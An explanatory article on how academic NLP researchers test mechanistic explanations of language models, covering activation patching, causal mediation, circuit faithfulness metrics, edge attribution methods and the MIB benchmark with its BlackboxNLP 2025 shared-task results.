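# Faithfulness, mediators and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: how academic NLP researchers test explanations of language models

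## Circuits, interventions and the researchers who study them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks produce their outputs by examining, and often altering, the numbers a network computes along the way. Much of their work concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). Developers design the training process but almost never know what procedure the trained model follows. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a demanding test of whether someone understands that procedure. The person should be able to use their knowledge of it to predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

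For years, most researchers devised their own measures to test the mechanisms they proposed, which made results hard to compare across studies. A group of mostly academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language, has tried to set common standards. The group includes Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, Aaron Mueller of Boston University and Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam.

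### A language model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a subject to the place where its verb will come. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input, and a neuron is a single entry in a vector of activations.

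Components add their outputs to a running sum, so each one's input is the total of the earlier outputs. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take the attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draw an edge wherever one component's output enters a later component's input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers in this field still use constantly, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each. Its graph has 32,491 edges. The number is so large because each head takes three separate inputs (its query, key and value), so every earlier component has three edges to it. Of the total, 31,320 edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

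A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that researchers propose as the part of the model performing a given task. The best-known example is identifying indirect objects, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

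An account like this contains two claims, one about which parts of the model produce the behavior and one about what each part does. The first could be right even if the second is wrong. Both cover only a single behavior on a single family of sentences, and the 26 heads may do quite different things elsewhere.

### Changing one thing at a time

Subject-verb agreement can illustrate how to find such a circuit. A competent model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and "is" to "are" after "The key on the cabinet". The second phrase is a counterfactual input for the first, which means that it is minimally changed but calls for a different answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov call it a corrupted input. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both phrases, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the first one wrong.

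The experimenter also needs a measure of the model's behavior. One option is the difference in probability between the two verbs, p(are) − p(is), which is positive when the model treats the subject as plural and negative when it treats the subject as singular. Other studies use the difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Both the measure and the counterfactual input affect what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name in the indirect-object sentence with a random one changes the task, because the model then has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is not the same as producing the right name.

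In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and stores the activation of one component, such as a particular head. The experimenter then runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", replaces that head's activation with the stored one, and lets all later components compute as usual. If p(are) − p(is) falls sharply, the head was passing on information that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The same procedure can test a single edge by changing only what one component passes to one other.

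The general vocabulary for this comes from the statistics of cause and effect. A mediator is an intermediate unit through which an input affects an output; in a language model it might be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define its indirect effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

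Here x is the input, m is the output measure, z is the mediator and z₁ is the value z takes without intervention. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets z to another value, z₂, without changing the input.

For example, suppose that after "The keys on the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.50 and "is" 0.10, so m = 0.40. Setting one neuron to its value from "The key on the cabinet" changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.15, so m = 0.25. The neuron's indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. If running the model on the singular sentence gives m = −0.30, the total change is 0.70, and this neuron accounts for about a fifth of it. Such shares need not add up to the whole, because components interact. Some papers subtract in the other order, and some report a proportional change instead of a difference.

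### Where the replacement value comes from

In the example, z₂ came from a counterfactual input, but researchers can use other sources to answer somewhat different questions. Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information in it. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues explain that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on an activation's usual level much as a sum depends on a constant term. They found the results of zero ablation noisy. If a component normally outputs values near 5, for example, setting it to 0 gives it a value it never normally takes, and the model may break for that reason alone.

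Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they share, so the result depends on which inputs are used. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the useful clue that one of the names is repeated.

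The third option is to use the component's value on another input, either one drawn at random or a matched counterfactual like "The key on the cabinet". Every value that the experimenter puts in is then one that the component really takes on some input. (Many researchers use "activation patching" loosely for all of these replacements; here it means the version with a counterfactual input.)

In the journal version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of intervention as a trade-off between precision and recall. Zero and mean ablation find nearly every component that affects the output, including ones irrelevant to the task. Ablating a neuron that responds to the word "dog" might make "is" less likely after "The dog", but that would not show that the neuron has anything to do with agreement in general. Patching from a matched counterfactual avoids this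 problem because the two inputs differ only in the number of the subject. But it misses components that the task needs if they behave the same way on both inputs. A head that signals that a verb is due next would have about the same activation after "keys" as after "key", so patching it would have almost no effect.

Redundancy can hide a component's effect whichever replacement value the experimenter chooses. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do little on ordinary runs and start copying the correct name only after the experimenter ablates the heads that usually do so. A small effect from removing one component can therefore mean either that the component does nothing or that other components compensated for its removal.

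### From probing to causal methods

Researchers in this tradition began by observing models without intervening on them, which is easier. Their main tool was the probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021) reviewed in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher records a trained model's activations on many sentences, then trains a second, usually small, model to predict some property from those activations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.

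A classifier's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information, because the researcher trains the classifier after the model has been trained, and its accuracy does not depend on what the model goes on to predict. Belinkov's review collects several results that illustrate the problem. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that some classifiers also do well on random labels by memorizing them, so a high score may reflect the classifier more than the model. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a given property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the activations.

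Researchers have intervened on models to test whether they use the information that probes detect, with mixed results. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model improved on sentences built to test agreement. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property that probes detect easily does not always do much damage. The two studies looked at different properties and different models, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they do establish that a probe's accuracy is not enough to determine whether a model uses a property.

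*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) gave the field a general way to intervene on language models, borrowed from the analysis of medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Mediation analysis separates the effect that runs through the aspirin, the mediator, from the rest. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Researchers can run a language model on the same sentence any number of times, under any intervention, whereas medical researchers can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

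They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set a single component to the value it would have had with "man".

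On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing only 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them. The researchers chose those ten for the size of their contribution, and they report that many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect. A small set of components can therefore match the whole even when the remaining components matter, because some of those increase the effect and others reduce it.

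A year later, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement. The researchers swapped the subject for its singular or plural counterpart and measured the indirect effect of each neuron in several sizes of GPT-2 and two other models. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing toward the top layers of GPT-2. When anything came between them, even a single adverb or a phrase like "on the cabinet" in "the keys on the cabinet", the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to nothing at the top.

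Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. This seems plausible, but the evidence shows only where in the model the effects are large. It does not describe what the neurons compute, and a single procedure that needs more steps when the subject is farther from the verb might also explain it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends the question from different sentence structures to different types of agreement.

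### The people and the three works

Many of these researchers meet at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks for language that runs alongside the large NLP conferences. Giulianelli and colleagues presented their agreement study there in 2018. The wider circle includes David Bau's group at Northeastern University, where Mueller worked before moving to Boston University, Atticus Geiger of the Pr(AI)²R Group, and Sarah Wiegreffe, who was at the research institute Ai2 when the benchmark described below came out. It also includes researchers outside academia, such as Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a co-author of the survey on mediators.

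Three of the group's works address the problem of standards. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov, is about fast methods for finding circuits, which estimate each edge's importance without testing it directly. Researchers had judged these methods by how much their circuits overlapped with known ones. Hanna and colleagues ask whether the circuits are faithful, and whether high overlap guarantees that they are. A circuit is faithful, roughly, if it still reproduces the model's behavior when everything outside it is ablated.

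*The Quest for the Right Mediator* appeared as a preprint later in 2024, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published it in March 2026. Its 13 authors ask which units an explanation should refer to, rather than focusing on particular methods. These units could be neurons, heads, whole layers, or directions that match no single neuron.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), whose 23 authors include Belinkov, Mueller and Hanna, provides a way to tell whether a new method improves on older ones by scoring methods on the same models, tasks and counterfactual inputs. BlackboxNLP adopted the benchmark for its 2025 shared task, an open competition whose results appear in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

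## Faithfulness: whether a circuit reproduces the model's behavior

Researchers study a circuit because it is far smaller than the model. Anyone who examines 300 edges instead of all 32,491 assumes that those 300 behave like the whole model on the task. If they do not, conclusions about the circuit may not hold for the model, so Hanna and colleagues treat faithfulness as the property that justifies studying circuits.

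### How to measure it

Their test runs the model on the original input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and patches every edge outside the circuit with the value it carries on the counterfactual input, "The key on the cabinet". Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source component outputs during this run, which may differ from its usual output because some of its own inputs may be patched. Information that the subject is plural can therefore reach the output only through the circuit. If "are" still scores higher than "is" by about the usual margin, the circuit is faithful.

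The usual margin differs from task to task, so the researchers rescale the result:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's average on the task's measure, b is the full model's average on the original inputs, and b′ is its average on the counterfactual inputs. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small has b = 0.16 and b′ = −0.16. A circuit with m = 0.12 would have a faithfulness of 0.28/0.32, or 0.875.

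A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit, in which every edge is patched. Scores can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small model, Pythia-70M, that scored 3.48. A circuit can score this high if it leaves out components that normally suppress the behavior, so a score far above 1 is also a failure.

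In their survey of mediators, Mueller and colleagues list five criteria for a circuit, of which faithfulness is one. The others are:

- Completeness: the circuit includes every component that matters to the task, even those that work against the right answer.
- Minimality: it includes nothing unnecessary. Without this criterion the whole model would count as an excellent circuit.
- Generalization: it still works on inputs unlike those used to find it.
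- Interpretability: a person can explain what its parts do. A circuit may be perfectly faithful while nobody knows what its heads compute.

Overlap is different again, because it compares two circuits with each other and does not involve running either of them.

### Estimating every edge's effect at once

The direct way to find a circuit is to patch each edge separately and keep those with large effects. For GPT-2 small that takes 32,491 runs per example, and larger models have many more edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes when an activation changes slightly. (The loss here is the task's measure with its sign flipped, so that lower is better.) For an edge from component u to component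 v,

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, measured on the original input. EAP multiplies the size of the change by the slope at the starting point, as if the loss followed a straight line.

EAP's estimate fails where the gradient at the starting point is zero. Suppose the loss is max(0, 2 − z), where z is one activation. Patching lowers z from 3 to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the loss is zero for all z above 2, so the gradient at z = 3 is 0. EAP therefore estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and would discard an edge that affects the loss.

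Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five steps, the points in this example are z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradients there are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0, which average −0.6, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × (−0.6) = 1.8. More steps would bring the estimate closer to 2.

The real method blends the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the model, and runs the whole model on each blend, rather than moving each activation along its own line as above. Five forward and backward passes provide gradients for every edge. Although the embeddings move in a straight line, activations deep in the model may not, so extra steps do not guarantee an accurate estimate.

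Averaging also lets KL divergence serve as the loss. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's whole output distribution is from the normal one, so it suits any task. EAP cannot use it because the divergence and its gradient are both zero before any patching.

### The GPT-2 small study

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks that GPT-2 small can do. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Starting from the output, they repeatedly added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They used absolute scores so that they could also include edges that work against the right answer.

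| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "… John gave a drink to" (Mary) | Exact patching passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG stall near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" (she) | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges; all three pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" (42 or more) | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
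| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" (Albania) | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) | EAP's circuits fail completely until they reach 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" (gems) | At 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 |

EAP failed on agreement partly because it chose many heads without choosing any edge into them. Such heads receive only counterfactual information and contribute nothing, so the researchers pruned them, which left no circuit at all at 100 and 200 edges. EAP also undervalued the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which was essential and which the other methods ranked highly.

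The perfect score on the category task may be misleading. Neither circuit based on exact patching did as well. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit scored highly because it lacked important heads that work against the right answer, which would make it faithful but incomplete.

It is not obvious why EAP-IG does better than EAP. Its estimates are not consistently closer to the true effects, and its ranking of all the edges agrees less well with the true ranking. But it does better on roughly the top 50 edges, and nearly all the others are irrelevant to the circuit. A simpler method, which averages the gradients on just the original and counterfactual inputs, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the gradient somewhere other than the original input. EAP-IG also matched or beat EAP on two larger models,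 GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, where the researchers left out exact patching because it takes so much compute.

### Overlap as a substitute

Before this study, the main evidence for EAP was that its circuits shared many components with circuits researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still be unfaithful if it lacks a connection that the others depend on.

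They also asked whether overlap between the circuits for two tasks shows that the model handles both in the same way. They added three tasks closely related to the original six and measured how faithful each task's circuit was on every other task. They then compared these scores with the overlap between the two tasks' circuits, defined as the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Faithfulness and overlap were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges.

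Much of this is unsurprising, since two circuits with almost nothing in common will rarely perform each other's tasks. Pairs with moderate overlap are more informative. The circuits for capitals and categories had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains why it did better on the other task. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each was highly faithful on the other's task.

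Overlap can still be a useful first check, and very low overlap suggests that two circuits are not interchangeable. But overlap weighs every component equally, and comparing a circuit with one found by hand assumes that the hand-found circuit is correct.

### Scores depend on the ablation

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the indirect-object task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable ways of measuring faithfulness and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of using the positions Wang and colleagues had specified, lowered it. Replacing activations with values from another input instead of averages also lowered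 it. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then computing the percentage.

Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

To test whether one choice is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose algorithms are known because a program called Tracr compiles them directly from code. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. This positional information is the same in every input, so patching the edge from another input changes nothing that matters, which makes the edge seem unnecessary. But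 setting the edge to zero destroys the information, which makes the edge seem essential.

Earlier researchers defined the true circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, then concluded that three automatic methods, all based on patching, had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined it as the edges needed under patching and had all three methods work on edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must contain everything the model needs to name the indirect object, including the parts that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to cover how the model picks the right one.

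A faithfulness score has a definite meaning once the researcher has stated the ablation, but scores from studies with different ablations are not comparable. Hanna and colleagues had expected mean ablation and patching to give similar results. Miller and colleagues found lower scores with patching than with mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated edges, as Hanna and colleagues do.

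### Many circuits for one task

Even with a fixed ablation, different circuits may score equally well. Hanna and colleagues accepted this, but expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system with several perfectly faithful circuits. Its input X is 0 or 1, two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. With B ablated to 0, A still gives the right answer, and vice versa, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Minimality does not settle which to choose, because {A} and {B} are equally small, but intervening on single components does. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the full system still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit {A} outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the full system under every such intervention, and it is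 also the only complete circuit, as Hanna and colleagues would expect.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same ambiguity in small trained networks, where they could test every candidate. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. As models grow, the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some very different sets of edges must produce almost the same output. The proof does not show that researchers' methods find such circuits.

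In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which the input contains five random words, a target, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency there. They extracted circuits three times for each condition and model, giving 75 in total, using ACDC, a method that removes edges one by one when patching them changes the output very little.

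In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different bands had nothing to do with word frequency. Those circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.37, but two extractions from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Edges found for only one band also helped with the other bands, by 81–97% as much as with their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

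The strict core of edges common to all five conditions did much worse, recovering 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. The model seems to have substitutes for some of the connections the task needs, and ACDC seems to keep different ones on different runs. If the circuits shared one indispensable set of edges, this core should have been enough.

These tests could in principle miss real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The two rules' circuits overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave results much like those for copying.

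Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured the effect of a common shortcut, which is to keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the method did not select. For the strict core, this inflated accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Hanna and colleagues' expectation may still hold in a narrow sense, because a truly complete circuit might be nearly unique. The 75 circuits are not complete, even though removing any one of them reduced accuracy almost to zero, because each omits edges that can perform the same function as some it includes. As Hanna and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a test of completeness that takes little compute, so researchers report circuits that are faithful and small. Such a circuit is better evidence that one route through the model is sufficient than that it is the only route.

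How interchangeable circuits are seems to depend on the case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits extracted under different combinations of seven analytic choices were not functionally interchangeable. Changing the method may therefore produce a functionally different circuit, while changing only the prompt's wording may not.

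### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behavior on a task a circuit can reproduce. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness does not show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. Faithfulness also does not show whether the circuit is specific to that task.

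Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this last point on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to pick the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks for each input, then kept those picked for at least half of a task's inputs. The circuits were consistent across a task's inputs, with these recurring components typically making up 88.6% of the circuit for a single input. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

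The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.23 between circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by RelP, another fast way of estimating each component's effect.

Circuits made of individual neurons showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the recurring neurons covered only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical input. A whole MLP block is probably too large a unit to be specific to one task. In one of the models, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks, which presumably do general work that any task needs.

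However, Li and Subramani selected components rather than edges, and edges may be more task-specific. In Hanna and colleagues' study, even unrelated tasks had a component overlap of about 0.25 or more, while their edge overlap was often 0.05 to 0.15. Circuits for two tasks can include the same MLP block but connect it to different parts of the model.

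## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: scoring methods that find circuits

A faithfulness score describes one circuit under one ablation. To compare two methods of finding circuits, researchers have to run both on the same models and prompts and have each produce circuits of several sizes, since a method that does well with 10% of the edges may do badly with 1%. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to make such comparisons possible. One of its two tracks scores circuits, and the other scores ways of locating a single concept, such as the carried digit in addition, inside a model's activations.

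### Tasks, models and hidden test data

The circuit track has four tasks. Interpretability researchers had already studied indirect object identification and two-digit arithmetic heavily, but few had studied the two tasks that Mueller and colleagues added. One is a set of multiple-choice questions about colors, which need no outside knowledge because the prompt contains the answer. For example, the prompt states that a box is brown, then asks what color the box is and offers four lettered answers. The other task is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set of grade-school science questions, also with four choices each.

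The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, so GPT-2 small is used only on the indirect-object task. There are 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual input, and the evaluation patches every edge outside the circuit with its value on that input. This fixes, though only by convention, the choices that Miller and colleagues varied to move one circuit's score from below 0% to above 100%.

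According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a team uploads either nine circuits, which contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model, or a score for every edge. Anyone can download the training, validation and public test prompts, but only the leaderboard's software runs the private test set. In the indirect-object task, the private prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The color task has 50 private test prompts, compared with 1,000 for indirect objects, so small differences between methods on the color task mean little.

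### Two measures from one curve

The benchmark calculates faithfulness with the formula given earlier, using the difference in logits between the right answer and the counterfactual input's answer. Plotting faithfulness against circuit size produces a curve for each method, from 0 for the empty circuit to 1 for the full model.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers mean two different things by a circuit. Some mean the part of the model responsible for doing the task well. Others mean the smallest part that reproduces the model's behavior, including its failures. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 is excellent in the first sense and flawed in the second, so the benchmark has two measures. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model, then

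CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, and 0 is best.

Circuit size is a weighted count of edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a single neuron, meaning one entry of a component's output vector, counts as a fraction of each of those edges. In GPT-2 small, where these vectors have 768 entries, the fraction is 1/768. Methods that select edges, components or neurons can then be compared on the same size scale.

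The evaluation measures f at a few sizes and uses those values to estimate the areas. Suppose it used only sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, and one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0, 1.4 and 1. Averaging neighboring values gives a CPR of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95. The distances from perfect faithfulness are 1, 0.4 and 0, so the CMD is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. A second method with faithfulness values of 0, 1 and 1 has a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. Because its middle circuit outperforms the model, the first method has the better CPR but the worse CMD.

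### The first results

EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points between the two inputs, had the best average score in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists private-test scores for four of the benchmark's baselines, and the table shows each baseline's average over 11 columns of results. Addition and subtraction share a column, and the last column comes from a fifth model, explained below.

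| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | Recovery of a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| EAP, patching | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending input embeddings | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

On CMD, EAP-IG barely beats plain EAP, and a random ordering of the edges scores 0.72. EAP-IG's lead on CPR is much larger, but a CPR above 1 is possible only if some circuits outperform the full model, so at least part of that lead comes from overshooting the full model's performance.

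In some results, the two measures conflict, as they do in the worked example. On the color questions with Llama-3.1, a version of EAP-IG that selects whole components had a CPR of 1.87, the highest of any baseline, while plain EAP had 1.00. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists their CMD scores in the same setting as 0.33 for that version and 0.09 for plain EAP.

Exact activation patching, which EAP approximates, did not always score best. It had the best CPR of the baselines on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it had a much worse CMD than EAP-IG (0.49 against 0.02). Measuring each edge exactly can still produce a poor circuit, because patching tests an edge with the rest of the model intact, while the evaluation removes most of the model at once.

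*Slaying the Hydra* gives an example from GPT-2 small, where the backup heads for indirect objects, measured one at a time, had a larger effect (0.74) than the heads they stand in for (0.14). When the researchers also held later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate, the backup heads had the smaller effect (0.60 against 1.16).

Nobody knows what the best possible CMD or CPR is for an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a fifth model, which the developers of the InterpBench collection had trained to contain a circuit they specified in advance. With this model, researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing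 scores about 0.5.

The methods rank differently on this test. EAP-IG with blended embeddings has the best average CMD in the table but the worst recovery of the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation has the worst CMD and the second-best recovery. Its CMD may be poor partly because the method estimates the effect of mean ablation, while the evaluation patches from counterfactual inputs. The CMD averages also come from four language models, while the recovery scores come from one small artificial model. Still, this is the only test in the circuit track with a known right answer, and its results do not support using CMD to judge whether a method finds the right edges.

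### The shared task and the leaderboard

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which edges to remove. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but its CMD of 0.03 was no better than EAP-IG's. They tested it on only three of the benchmark's combinations of model and task.

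Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to choose edges after scoring them. They found that EAP-IG can score an edge positively on some samples of the training data and negatively on others, and they discarded such edges. This produced some of the lowest CMDs in the competition, including 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. For Llama-3.1 on the color questions, however, the CMD was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD on the indirect-object task was 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen-2.5.

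The organizers found no clear winner and concluded that the best method seemed to depend on the measure. They also noted that nobody had compared how much computation the methods need, and that most entries left many combinations blank.

The leaderboard stayed open, and by September 2026 its top score was far above these. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for its method, MAttr, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for every edge by training on almost exactly the quantity that CPR measures. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring edges, patches the others, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference.

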